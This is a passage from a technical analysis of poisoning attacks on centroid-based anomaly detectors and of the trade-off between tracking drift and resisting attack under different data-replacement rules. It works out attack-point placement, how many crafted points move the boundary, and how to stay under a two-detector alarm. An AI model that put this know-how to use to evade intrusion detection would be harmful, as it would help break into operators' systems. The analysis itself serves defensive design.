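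With the windows matched in this way, oldest-out is harder to attack than average-out. An attacker needs roughly 330, 1,390 and 3,340 points to achieve displacements of 0.18, 1 and 3 radii under oldest-out, compared with 180, 1,000 and 3,000 under average-out. The advantage is proportionally largest for near targets, because oldest-out's longer window gives each clean point the same small weight until it leaves, while average-out immediately starts to discount all the clean data. However, oldest-out requires the operator to store 1,999 points.

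Random-out has no such compensation. Its centroid is the plain mean of n real points, so its variance is about twice that of average-out with the same n. The expected speed of the attack is the same under both rules. Random-out also has to store all n points, so average-out is the better choice for a plain centroid detector.

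## Removing the most similar point

Nearest-out removes the stored point most similar to the new one, whereas average-out, random-out and oldest-out remove old data without considering the new point. For example, if normal web requests fall into two well-separated groups, each new request replaces one from its own group, so many requests of one kind cannot displace the other kind. This keeps the training set varied, and Kloft and Laskov at first expected it to make an attack harder.

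The rule stops the simplest attack. In the example with readings 8, 9, 11 and 12, the radius is 3 and the attacker's target is 14.5. The attacker sends 13, which replaces the 12 and moves the centroid to 10.25. The new boundary is 13.25, but a reading there is most similar to the attacker's 13 and replaces it, so the centroid moves only to about 10.31. Every later boundary point replaces the previous one in the same way. This attack can never move the centroid past 10.33, so the detector never accepts anything above 13.33.

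However, nearest-out also lets the attacker choose which old point the detector removes. A reading just under 10 is closer to 9 than to 11, so it replaces the 9 and moves the centroid almost as far as the first attack point did. An attacker who always makes the largest available move can get 14.5 accepted with six points, compared with three under keep-all and two under average-out, so nearest-out is slower to move in this example.

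### The best single step

The geometry is easier to see in two dimensions, for example in a disc of radius 3 centred on the origin, with stored points at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a target far to the right. Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region containing every location closer to that point than to any other stored point. Here the four cells are the four quarters of the disc, so a new point in the top right quarter removes (1, 1).

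The centroid moves by the difference between the new point and the removed one, divided by n, so the attacker wants the new point as far as possible to the right of the point it replaces. In the top right quarter, the best place is the corner at (3, 0), where the border between the two right-hand regions meets the edge of the disc. A point just above the border there replaces (1, 1) and lies 2 units to its right. In the top left quarter, the gain is only 1 unit, because the region stops at the vertical line through the centroid. The attacker therefore chooses the corner, which moves the centroid 2/4 = 0.5 units to the right, compared with 0.75 under average-out.

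After this step, the boundary point straight ahead is closest to the attacker's own first point, and replacing it would gain only 0.125 units. However, the regions of the remaining points have expanded into the space left by removing (1, 1), and the region of (−1, 1) now reaches past the centroid to a corner near (1.5, 2.6). A new point at that corner replaces (−1, 1), which is on the far side of the disc, and moves the centroid about 0.63 units to the right, more than the first attack point did.

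Kloft and Laskov state the general problem in the same terms. For each stored point xⱼ, they look for the location x that maximizes

(x − xⱼ) · a,

where a is the direction of the target, x must be closer to xⱼ than to any other stored point, and x must lie within the sphere. They then compare the best location in each region and choose the one that gives the largest gain.

Under average-out, adding a boundary point on the line to the target always moves the centroid toward the target by exactly one radius divided by n. Under nearest-out, the centroid moves less than this if the removed point was ahead of it, and can move more if the removed point was behind it.

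This method finds the best single step, but Kloft and Laskov did not prove that repeating it gives the best long attack. Repeating the best single step is optimal under keep-all and average-out, but under nearest-out each new point also changes the regions for later points. Their experiments therefore show what one attack can achieve, and a better-planned attack might be faster.

### Points that can no longer be removed

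The sphere can move completely out of a stored point's region. The detector then rejects every new point that falls in that region, so nothing can remove the stored point. Kloft and Laskov call such stored points immune. They stay in the training set permanently and continue to hold the centroid back.

In the example with single numbers, the reading 8 is the closest stored point for everything below 8.5, as long as 9 is still in the set. Once the centroid passes 11.5, the detector accepts nothing below 8.5, so the 8 can no longer be removed.

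A short calculation, which is not in Kloft and Laskov's paper, shows how much protection immune points could provide. Suppose that k of the n stored points are immune and that their average position is the original centroid. The attacker can place each of the others at most one radius ahead of the centroid, so the displacement D satisfies

D ≤ (n − k)(D + 1)/n, which gives D ≤ (n − k)/k.

With 100 stored points, one immune point would limit the displacement to 99 radii, ten would limit it to nine, and 50 would limit it to one. A few immune points therefore provide little protection against targets just outside the boundary.

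An attacker can also prevent points from becoming immune. In Kloft and Laskov's simulated attack, the attacker replaced any point about to become immune, even if replacing another point would have moved the centroid further at that step. Honest users would not do this, so after a large legitimate change, a nearest-out detector could keep some obsolete points indefinitely.

### The effect of dimension

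The speed of the attack depends on the shapes of all the regions, so Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for it and simulated the attack instead. They drew 100 training points from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction and set the radius to give an expected false positive rate of 0.001. They chose a random direction of attack, added 500 attack points and recorded the displacement after each one. They repeated this for data with 2 to 100 dimensions and averaged the results over ten runs.

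The displacement grew linearly with the number of attack points, and it grew faster in higher dimensions. In low dimensions, nearest-out performed about as well as keep-all over the 500 attack points. After that many points, keep-all limits the displacement to about 1.79 radii, while average-out allows five. In high dimensions, nearest-out was less secure than average-out. In their 2010 conference paper, Kloft and Laskov wrote more cautiously that nearest-out approaches the insecurity of average-out as the dimension increases.

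They explain the trend with a rough argument about volume. Suppose the regions are n equal balls that together fill the sphere. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so each small ball has a radius of

r / n^(1/d).

If each attack point gains about that distance, the attack's speed relative to average-out is n^(−1/d). For 100 points, this is 0.10 in two dimensions, 0.56 in eight and 0.95 in 100. In two dimensions, 100 regions must be small to fit inside a disc, so a new point can't lie far from the one it replaces. In 100 dimensions, each region can be almost as wide as the whole sphere and still have only a hundredth of its volume.

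The argument gets the direction right but not the size. It predicts a displacement of only half a radius after 500 attack points in two dimensions, well below the keep-all figure. It also never gives a speed above that of average-out, although the simulated attack was faster. It assumes an average region and a gain equal to that region's radius, while the attacker picks the best corner of the best region.

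The attack can be faster than average-out because a point in many dimensions can resemble a stored point in ways unrelated to the target. The following figures come from a new calculation for Gaussian data. In 100 dimensions, a false positive rate of 0.001 requires a radius of about 12.2 standard deviations, so a stored point two standard deviations behind the centroid is 0.16 radii behind it. A new point can share some of the stored point's sideways displacement, lying half a radius to the side of the line of attack, and still be 0.87 radii ahead of the centroid. If it falls in the stored point's region, the gain is 0.87 + 0.16 = 1.03 radii, slightly more than average-out allows.

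Extra dimensions stop helping the attacker once they outnumber the stored points. The n stored points and the direction of the target span at most n + 1 dimensions. If the attacker moves a new point out of that space by a distance h, its squared distance from every stored point increases by h², so the same stored point is still the closest. The move brings the new point no nearer the target, and it adds h² to the point's squared distance from the centroid, which uses up some of the radius. Kloft and Laskov prove that a best attack point always exists within the smaller space. Their simulations stopped at 100 dimensions, so the claim for higher dimensions depends on this proof.

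An operator considering nearest-out should therefore check how many directions account for most of the variance in the data, because the number of recorded features can be misleading. The web requests had about 16.8 million possible features, but Kloft and Laskov found that 250 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variance in samples of 1,000 requests. The volume estimate puts the speed of an attack on 1,000 points in 250 dimensions at 97 percent of the average-out speed. For a detector that watches two sensor readings, the estimate is about 3 percent, though it was too low for two dimensions in the simulation.

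### The test on recorded web requests

Kloft and Laskov then tested nearest-out on real data. They represented normal traffic with a random sample of 2,950 of the 145,069 requests recorded at the Fraunhofer institute FIRST. The targets came from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to launch known attacks. The researchers ran 20 exploits in a virtual network, recorded 69 attack requests, and adjusted incidental details such as web addresses to match the normal traffic.

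For each trial they trained a detector on 250 normal requests and set the radius for a false positive rate of 0.001 on those same requests. That rate allows only a quarter of a false positive in 250 requests, so the sphere had to enclose them all. They chose one attack request from each of the 20 exploits and, with the attacker supplying all the new data, added poisoning points until the detector accepted it.

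Every attack succeeded after overwriting 2 to 35 percent of the training set, or about 5 to 88 requests. An earlier version of the paper gives the range as 0 to 35 percent. Five points would move an average-out detector only 0.02 radii, so at least one target probably lay very close to the boundary. The smallest distance Kloft and Laskov measured with 1,000 training requests was 0.058 radii, which suggests that the smaller training set put some exploits closer to the boundary.

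The centroid moved at about half the theoretical speed for average-out. Kloft and Laskov had expected the two speeds to be about the same with roughly 250 dimensions, and in the earlier version they write that the result "somewhat contradicts our expectation". They attribute the difference to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests. For example, the detector scales every request to a standard length, which prevents the attacker from using some of the best locations.

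This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Kloft and Laskov ran the full-control attack on real requests only against nearest-out, because they considered the other fixed-window rules easy to attack. They compared a measured attack on one rule with a theoretical limit for another. If real requests are hard to craft, that difficulty might also halve the attack's speed under average-out, so this result doesn't show that nearest-out doubles the effort an attack requires.

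The test is also weak evidence that displacement keeps growing linearly. Each exploit gave one measurement, taken when the attack succeeded, and Kloft and Laskov fitted a straight line through the 20 results. At the largest number of attack points, 35 percent of the training set, the theoretical displacement is 0.35 radii for average-out and 0.30 for keep-all. The linear and logarithmic curves are so close over this range that 20 scattered results can't show which fits better. The evidence for linear growth over longer distances comes from the simulation with Gaussian data.

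### What data of this age and size can show

The web test shows that someone could successfully attack this rule using real exploits and a modest number of constructed requests, but not how often such attacks would succeed today. The requests came from one institute over ten days, and Kloft and Laskov first published the results in 2010. Several of the exploits target versions 4.0 and 5.0 of Microsoft's IIS web server, which ran on Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000. The distances between normal requests and exploits, and therefore the number of attack points needed, could be quite different for modern software.

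The test also can't show how well nearest-out handles changes in normal traffic over months, because it uses a random sample from ten days that mixes different hours and days. *Building a large, realistic and labeled HTTP URI dataset* describes a larger collection of 47 million requests made to a public website at the University of Seville over six months, each labeled as normal or an attack. The records include each request's address and method, the response code and the size, but not the request body, which Kloft and Laskov used. Researchers could use these records to test the replacement rules over a much longer period, but they would need a somewhat different detector.

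More data alone would not settle the matter. In *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets*, Bönninghausen, Uetz and Henze warn that researchers have found previously unknown flaws in public intrusion-detection data and that a poor choice of dataset can lead to invalid conclusions.

The web test does not demonstrate a practical attack on detectors with curved boundaries. Kloft and Laskov used a linear measure of similarity, so they could build attack requests by combining ordinary ones. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on a related attack, points out that for nonlinear measures Kloft and Laskov's method finds only an ideal point in the detector's internal space, and the attacker still has to find a real input that corresponds to it.

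The simulation and the web test come from the same two researchers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, summarizes their analysis of poisoned centroid detectors, so it is not independent confirmation. A more useful test would attack average-out and nearest-out with the same requests, crafted by the same method, so that any difference in speed between the two fixed-window rules would be due to the rules. It would continue until the centroid had moved at least one radius, where the linear and logarithmic curves are far enough apart to distinguish.

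## Choosing how much history to keep when normal behaviour changes

Operators remove old training data so that a detector can follow drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review, describes two common responses to a detected change. The system either discards old data and retrains on a recent window, or keeps the old samples and gives the new ones more weight. For a centroid detector, one can measure both the benefit and the drawback of discarding old data by counting the new points it takes to move the centroid a given distance.

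### After a sudden shift

Suppose normal data jump to a new mean and stay there, and the detector still accepts them for training. Under average-out, each new point closes 1/n of the remaining gap, so (1 − 1/n)^i of the original gap is left after i points. This falls to a tenth after about n ln 10 points, or 2.3n. Under oldest-out, i of the n stored points are new after i updates, and all of them are new after n. Under keep-all, new points make up i/(n + i) of the data, which reaches 90 percent only after 9n updates.

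| Share of the shift covered | Keep-all | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | n | 0.69n | 0.5n |
| 90 percent | 9n | 2.3n | 0.9n |
| 99 percent | 99n | 4.6n | 0.99n |

These figures are averages. Under oldest-out, the order of the old points can delay the 90 percent mark, but never beyond n points. Random-out has the same average as average-out. Even an oldest-out window of 2n − 1 points, which is as steady as average-out, covers 90 percent of the shift after about 1.8n points.

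For keep-all, n is the whole history, so the delay grows with the detector's age. After ten days of steady traffic, a keep-all detector takes another 90 days to cover 90 percent of a shift, and after a year it takes nine more years. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that the standard window-based drift detectors flag a change without showing how much new data reliable retraining requires. The table gives that amount only for the centroid.

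The assumption that the detector still accepts the new data is a strong one, because normal points often lie far from the mean relative to the detector's radius. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian data that Kloft and Laskov simulated, the radius is about 12.2 standard deviations, and a typical normal point lies about 10 from the mean. If the mean shifted by only 0.57 radii, the detector would reject about half of all normal points. After a much larger shift, it would reject nearly all of them, so its centre would hardly move.

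### Steady drift under keep-all

Suppose the normal mean moves a distance v in the same direction with every new point, and ignore scatter for now. A keep-all detector's centroid is the average of all its training data. The mean of the drifting points is about halfway along the path, and the original clean data keep the centroid closer to the start. The newest point is therefore ahead of the centroid by at least half the distance the normal mean has moved. The detector rejects the point when that gap exceeds the radius.

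A keep-all detector therefore can't track steady drift for more than two radii in total, however slow the drift is. If such a detector starts with 1,000 clean points and normal behaviour moves one radius per 1,000 new points, it begins rejecting normal data after about 1,414 new points. If the drift is ten times slower, this happens after about 19,050 new points, when normal behaviour has moved 1.9 radii.

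Once rejection starts, the centroid stops while normal behaviour moves on, so each later point is further outside the sphere than the one before. Scatter in real data makes the failure more gradual but doesn't prevent it. The detector still accepts the normal points nearest the old centroid, and these keep the centroid from catching up. The false positive rate climbs until the detector flags nearly everything, and it doesn't recover without intervention.

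### The shared speed limit

A fixed window avoids this failure if the drift is slow enough. The calculation below is new and uses the update rules to find how slow the drift must be.

Under average-out, the centroid moves 1/n of the way to each new point. To keep pace with a drift of v per point it must trail the newest point by nv, because only then is each step equal to v. The detector admits the point if nv is no more than r. The fastest drift it can follow is therefore

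v = r/n per point.

Under oldest-out, the points in the window are (n + 1)/2 updates old on average. The centroid trails the newest point by v(n + 1)/2, and the fastest drift is

v = 2r/(n + 1) per point.

In the long run, an attacker who supplies all the data can move the two detectors at exactly these speeds. Shortening the window to follow faster drift therefore raises the attacker's speed by the same factor, while lengthening it to slow the attacker also lowers the fastest drift the detector can follow.

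The formulas also give the largest usable window, which is r/v for average-out and 2r/v − 1 for oldest-out. Consider a sensor with one reading a minute, a radius of 3 units and a legitimate drift of 0.2 units a day. Normal behaviour takes 15 days, or 21,600 readings, to move one radius, so the largest window is 21,600 readings for average-out and 43,199 for oldest-out. With either window at its maximum, an attacker in full control could move the centroid one radius every 15 days once the attack is under way. If a dangerous target lies a fifth of a radius outside the boundary, the attacker would need three days to reach it under average-out.

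A similar limit appears in work that had no such attacker in mind. Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *MemStream*, present a streaming anomaly detector with a fixed memory, and argue that the memory should be smaller than

2σ√(d(1 + ε)) / α,

where σ is the standard deviation of the data in each of d dimensions, α is the drift per point and ε is a small allowance. The quantity σ√(d(1 + ε)) is the radius of a sphere that contains nearly all normal points, so the limit has the form 2r/v, almost the same as the one for oldest-out. They reached it by asking when old and new normal data stop overlapping. The geometry explains the agreement: a sphere of radius r is 2r wide, and under steady drift the window's points must all fit across it.

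Scatter in the normal data makes the comparison worse for the operator. An attacker can place every point on the boundary in the chosen direction, but normal points fall on all sides of their moving mean, and the detector rejects some of them. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian data, average-out can by a rough calculation keep up with drift of at most a little under 0.4r/n, compared with the attacker's speed of r/n. At that limit, the detector would flag more than a tenth of normal points.

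### Why another schedule of forgetting does not help

No policy based only on age or chance can let the detector follow drift faster than an attacker can move the detector, because the same number determines both speeds. That number, A, is the mean age of the training data, weighted by each point's influence on the centroid, with the newest point counted as one update old.

Under steady drift, the centroid trails the next point by vA, so the detector can follow drift at speeds up to r/A. The earlier argument for the long-run speed of an attack on oldest-out holds for any set of weights if A replaces (n + 1)/2, so the attack also moves at r/A. The mean age A is (n + 1)/2 for oldest-out and n for both average-out and random-out. Under keep-all, A grows without limit and both speeds fall towards zero.

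A different schedule can still change how an attack begins. As the earlier comparison of matched windows showed, oldest-out protects better than average-out against targets just outside the boundary, although the attack's long-run speed is the same under both.

This calculation doesn't cover rules that examine the content of a point, such as nearest-out. But an attacker can always send the same sequence of points that a genuine drift would have produced. Any rule that works only from the incoming values will respond to both in the same way, so an attacker can move the detector at least as fast as the fastest drift it follows. To tell the two apart, an operator needs information from outside the stream, such as an inspection of some of the data or a record of planned changes.

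### Tests of replacement rules on drifting data

Bhatia and colleagues compared replacement rules in a working detector, which few other studies have done. Their system uses a small neural network to turn each record into a list of numbers, and scores the record by its distance from the most similar records in memory. It adds a record to memory if the score is below a threshold β, which serves the same purpose as the radius. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

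On KDDCUP99, an old and widely used set of network records, oldest-out reached 0.980. Random-out and a rule that removes the least recently used record both reached 0.946, and a memory that never changed reached 0.938. Bhatia and colleagues attribute oldest-out's higher score to its keeping an accurate picture of the current trend.

The mean age of the stored records may explain much of the difference. When both memories hold 256 records, those in the oldest-out memory are on average about half as old as those in the random-out memory. Doubling the oldest-out memory to 512 records brought its mean age close to that of random-out with 256, and its score fell to 0.946, the same as random-out's. With 1,024 records it fell to 0.811. One dataset isn't enough to establish this explanation, but a fair test of replacement rules should match the memories for mean age as well as size.

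In the same experiments, an admission rule stopped a detector from learning. The detector scored 0.980 with β at 1, but 0.938 with β at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, the same as with no updates.

Two features of the test limit what an operator can conclude from it. About 80 percent of the KDDCUP99 records are attacks, so the researchers followed an established practice of treating attacks as normal and ordinary traffic as anomalous. The detector was therefore following changes in attack traffic. They also tuned the memory size and threshold with oldest-out as the default rule, and the other rules might have done better with their own settings. On NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of the same data, accuracy rose from 0.670 with 16 stored records to 0.991 with 16,384, with no peak at a moderate size.

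Bhatia and colleagues also ran a limited poisoning test on NSL-KDD, putting one known anomaly into the detector's memory at the start. With a loose threshold, AUC was 0.771 when the score depended on the single most similar record and 0.888 when it depended equally on the three most similar. With a suitable threshold, AUC was between 0.933 and 0.967. Averaging over three neighbours helps because one planted record can't make similar anomalies look normal. An attacker who got three such records into memory would remove that protection. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the detector.

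*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared training windows of 100 to 2,000 points in a neural network detector. After the drift, the largest window adapted more slowly than the smallest but ended up more accurate. The 1,000-point window was second in accuracy, clearly behind the largest, but adapted much faster than it did. The final system combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 points so that some react quickly while others stay stable.

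### Reservoir sampling

Recent data may not represent behaviour that comes and goes. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, warns that updating a model on recent traffic can sharply reduce its accuracy on historical traffic, some of which still occurs on the network. An operator may therefore want to keep a sample of all past data, which takes less storage than keeping everything.

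Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of all the points that have arrived so far, or of all the admitted points if the detector has an admission rule. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) describe the procedure in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*. The first k points all go into memory. After that, the i-th point to arrive goes in with probability k/i and overwrites a stored point chosen at random.

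The effect on a centroid follows in one line. The i-th admitted point enters with probability k/i and, if it enters, moves the centroid by (x − c)/k on average. The expected move is the product,

(k/i) · (x − c)/k = (x − c)/i,

which is the keep-all update. Reservoir sampling therefore reproduces the keep-all curve in expectation, with a fixed amount of memory. The detector also adapts to drift just as slowly as under keep-all. Individual attacks stay close to the average: with 1,000 stored points, the standard deviation at a displacement of one radius is no more than about 0.045 radii. A plain centroid detector gains nothing from this, because under keep-all it needs to store only the mean and a count. The method is useful for detectors that compare new data with actual stored examples, as MemStream does.

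Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that an attacker who watches the memory can, in principle, make the sample misleading. The attacker sends numbers between 0 and 1, starting in the middle, and moves to the upper half of the remaining range whenever the sampler keeps a number and to the lower half whenever it doesn't. If the sampler decides on each number independently and never overwrites, every number it has kept ends up below every number it has discarded. A reservoir does nearly as badly. But each step halves the range, so a thousand steps require numbers about a thousand binary digits long, and Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call the attack "theoretical only".

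For data of realistic precision they prove a guarantee. Fix a finite collection of regions in which the data might fall. If the reservoir holds at least

k = 2(ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

points, where |R| is the number of regions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of the sample in every region is within ε of its share of the whole stream. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the entire memory after every point. For a sensor with a million possible readings, where the regions are all the ranges from one reading to another, an error of 5 percentage points and a failure probability of 1 percent require about 25,800 stored points. That number does not depend on the length of the stream. A slightly larger reservoir keeps the sample representative throughout the stream, not only at the end.

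*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) later showed that a guarantee of this kind is possible for exactly those collections of regions that a learner can learn one example at a time against an adversary. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) still presents reservoir sampling as robust to adversaries who adapt.

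The theorems guarantee that the sample is representative of the stream, including any points an attacker added. If crafted points make up 30 percent of the admitted data, they will make up about 30 percent of the sample. Sampling therefore doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the data, though the attacker can't exploit it to gain a larger one.

### Permanent trusted points

An operator can also inspect some points and never remove them. They work like the immune points that nearest-out can leave behind by accident, except that the operator decides how many there are. If trusted points centred on the original mean carry a share τ of the centroid's weight, the bound for immune points becomes

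D ≤ 1/τ − 1.

Trusted points must carry about 85 percent of the weight to keep out the farthest of Kloft and Laskov's 20 web exploits, which needs a displacement of 0.179. An operator could give a hundred inspected points that much weight by counting each one many times, but the centroid would then depend on how typical those points are.

The same bound applies to legitimate change. If the normal mean shifts by a distance s, the centroid settles τs short of the new mean, so the detector accepts the new behaviour only if s is no more than r/τ. An attacker's target can lie equally far from the original centre. With τ at 85 percent, the detector can adapt to a permanent shift of at most 1.18 radii, and less if the data have scatter. Trusted points limit how far the centroid can move in total, whereas a window limits only how fast it moves.

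Trusted points suit a process that should stay in one region indefinitely, such as a machine with a fixed operating range. If the region itself moves, the operator has to inspect new points and retire old ones. Inspection provides the outside information needed to tell drift from attack, so that only verified changes move the trusted centre. But the operator must then label data regularly, which retraining on the detector's own output was meant to avoid.

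### Running a slow detector beside a fast one

Another compromise is to run two detectors with different windows on the same stream and compare their results. If the system accepts a point only when both detectors do, the detector that adapts more slowly limits how fast an attacker can succeed. It also limits how fast the system can follow drift, so the pair is no better than the slower detector alone.

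Comparing the two centroids is more useful. When the data move at a steady speed, a centroid with a longer average-out window trails further behind, and the distance between the two centroids is the speed multiplied by the difference in window size. Suppose the windows hold 1,000 and 10,000 points and the system alerts an operator when the centroids are more than 0.1 radii apart. To stay below that threshold, an attacker can move no faster than one radius per 90,000 points. Moving both detectors by 0.18 radii then takes about 15,200 points, compared with 1,800 for the slow detector alone. At the web institute's rate, that is about 25 hours instead of three. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian data, random variation would separate the centroids by only about 0.02 radii, so false alarms from noise would be rare.

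The comparison detects change but can't identify its cause. Legitimate drift faster than one radius per 90,000 points, or about six days of the institute's traffic, also raises the alarm. Traffic that varies with the time of day could raise it every day, unless both windows covered whole days. Someone therefore has to investigate each alarm. The system should not discard its history automatically, because an attacker who could trigger that response would replace a large clean training set with a small recent one.

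Deployed systems also compare old and new models, though often for accuracy rather than security. AWS explains that the expected range in its CloudWatch monitoring service can shift when a model trained on the most recent data outperforms the current one. If such a comparison tests the models on recent data that has been poisoned, a poisoned model could win by fitting that data well. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studies whether and when a retrained intrusion detector should replace its predecessor. It also cites work on a self-updating malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels, even without an attacker.

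### How much history deployed products use

Several vendors publish how much history their detectors use. The table draws on Okta's *About behavior types*, which covers sign-in monitoring; AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* and *RANDOM_CUT_FOREST*; Palo Alto Networks' *Multiple suspicious user accounts were created* (2026); and a Microsoft reference page for its Sentinel security service.

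| Product and what it checks | History used |
|---|---|
| Okta, sign-in from a new country | Last 10 successful sign-ins |
| Okta, sign-in from a new city or device | Last 20 successful sign-ins |
| Okta, sign-in from a new IP address | Last 50 successful sign-ins |
| AWS CloudWatch, unusual value of a metric | Up to two weeks |
| AWS random cut forest, unusual record in a stream | 100,000 records by default |
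| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR, user creating several rare accounts | 30 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel, action uncommon for this user | 10 days |
| Microsoft Sentinel, user's first time performing an action | 180 days |

These products do not use the sphere around a mean, so the formulas above don't give the effort needed to attack them. The figures do show that vendors match the amount of history to the detector's task, using more to decide whether a user has ever done something than to decide whether an action is unusual at present. In another description of Sentinel, Microsoft gives the full range of its windows as 7 to 180 days. Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals* says that detectors constantly update their baselines because networks change, and defines the training period as how far back each detector looks when it updates.

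Okta's defaults show how quickly a short window drops older behaviour. After ten successful sign-ins from abroad, a number customers can change, a traveller's home country counts as new. One successful sign-in from an attacker's country also makes that country familiar for the next ten successful sign-ins, so the protection depends on preventing that first success.

Whether a window counts points or days also matters when an attacker can send extra traffic. In a window of n points, each extra point pushes out an old one. A 14-day window keeps each clean point for 14 days however much traffic arrives, so during a short burst it behaves like keep-all.

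For data with a regular cycle, Bhatia and colleagues say the memory should hold more than one full cycle. On the institute's web servers, this lower limit is about 14,500 requests for a daily cycle and 101,500 for a weekly one. The drift calculation gives the upper limit. If normal behaviour moves more than one radius within a cycle, no averaging window can meet both limits, and the operator needs a model that represents the cycle explicitly, as CloudWatch does for hourly, daily and weekly patterns.

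The random cut forest function builds 100 trees by default, each from a sample of 256 records, and removes records at random, with older ones more likely to go. AWS advises a smaller time setting when data change rapidly. According to *Step 3*, an AWS tutorial for the service that offered this function, the company began deleting customers' applications on January 27, 2026. But a current product, described in AWS's *Anomaly detection in Amazon OpenSearch Service*, uses the same algorithm.

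CloudWatch users can exclude chosen periods, such as a software deployment, from training, which brings in outside information that age-based rules don't use. AWS also gives them an example query for building a simpler detector, which sets the upper limit three standard deviations above the median of the past hour. The query has no admission rule, so values it has flagged still count towards the next limit. It also recalculates the spread from the same hour of data, so an attacker who sends widely varying values can widen the accepted range without moving its centre.

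## Attackers who supply only part of the data

Most of the calculations so far apply to an attacker who supplies every new point. A working detector also receives normal data during an attack, and those points pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov call the assumption of full control too pessimistic and analyze an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the incoming data. Under average-out, such an attacker can move the centroid only a limited distance on average, no matter how long the attack lasts.

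### Why the centroid stops

In one model of this attack, each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from a normal user otherwise. Normal points scatter around the original centroid and do not drift. The detector admits all normal points, even after the attack has moved the sphere. The attacker's best point is still the one on the sphere's boundary that lies on the line to the target.

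Suppose the attacker supplies two of every ten points and has already moved the centroid 0.1 radii. Each attack point lies one radius ahead of the centroid and pushes it forward by 1/n radii. Each normal point lies, on average, 0.1 radii behind the centroid and pulls it back by 0.1/n radii. Over ten points, the two attack points push the centroid forward by 2/n radii and the eight normal points pull it back by 0.8/n, so it still advances. At a displacement of 0.25 radii, the eight normal points pull it back by 8 × 0.25/n = 2/n radii, which cancels the attacker's push, and the centroid stops.

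In general, the expected change in displacement at each arrival is

[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n,

which is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). The remaining gap to this ceiling shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − ν)/n with every arrival. After t arrivals, counting normal points as well as the attacker's, the expected displacement is therefore

D = ν/(1 − ν) · [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^t].

The ceiling is about 0.01 radii if the attacker supplies 1 percent of the data, 0.053 for 5 percent, 0.25 for 20 percent and a full radius for 50 percent. As ν approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit and the formula becomes D = t/n, the result for full control.

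The fraction ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of attack points per normal point. To hold the centroid D radii from its original position, an attacker therefore has to send D attack points for every normal one. Solving for the share gives

ν = D / (1 + D).

This is the critical share. With exactly this share, the expected displacement approaches D without ever reaching it, so the attacker needs slightly more.

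Kloft and Laskov checked the formula with simulated data. They drew normal points uniformly from a circle, set n to 100,000 and gave the attacker 5 percent of the stream. Over 500,000 arrivals, the average displacement across ten runs closely followed the predicted curve, which levels off near 0.053 radii.

Their paper appears to contain a slip just after it introduces the ceiling. The printed condition is that the attack fails if the target's distance from the original centre is less than ν/(1 − ν). The inequality should be reversed, since an attack fails when the target is too far away. The distance should also be measured from the boundary of the sphere.

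### Keep-all has the same ceiling

The ceiling assumes an attacker who supplies only part of the data, whereas the exponential bound for keep-all assumes the attacker supplies all of it. Kloft and Laskov describe the ceiling as a "much stronger security guarantee" than the keep-all bound, but a fair comparison has to give both detectors the same stream.

The calculation for keep-all is new and uses the logarithmic clock introduced earlier. As data accumulate, the forward push and the backward pull shrink together, so they balance at the same displacement as before. Replacing t/n with ln(1 + t/n) in the average-out formula gives, for large n,

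D ≈ ν/(1 − ν) · [1 − (1 + t/n)^(−(1 − ν))].

The ceiling is again ν/(1 − ν), but a keep-all detector approaches it much more slowly. For an attacker with a 16 percent share, the ceiling is 0.190 radii, so a target that requires a displacement of 0.18 radii is 94.5 percent of the way to it. Reaching that target takes about 3.5n arrivals under average-out and about 31n under keep-all.

Oldest-out has the same ceiling on average, because the new points and the stored points must again balance, but it reaches that ceiling sooner. While only clean points are leaving, D + 1 grows by a factor of 1 + ν/n at each arrival. Later, some of the points that leave are the attacker's. The table gives the total number of arrivals, as a multiple of n, needed for a displacement of 0.18 radii.

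| Attacker's share | Oldest-out | Average-out | Keep-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 50 percent | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 20 percent | 0.83 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 percent | 1.3 | 3.5 | 31 |
| 15.5 percent | 1.7 | 4.7 | 110 |
| 15 percent | never, on average | never, on average | never, on average |

The three policies differ little when the attacker controls all the data, but they differ greatly when the attacker supplies just enough to succeed. If the attacker supplied 16 percent of the data, an average-out detector with a window of 1,000 on the institute's web servers would withstand the attack for about five hours. A keep-all detector that had already collected ten days of the same traffic would withstand it for more than eight months.

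With windows matched for mean age, oldest-out was harder to attack than average-out when the attacker had full control, but it is easier to attack when the attacker supplies 16 percent of the data. At that share, an oldest-out window of 1,999 points fails after about 2,520 arrivals, while average-out with n = 1,000 fails after about 3,450. Near the ceiling, the outcome depends on the last traces of clean data, which average-out never discards completely.

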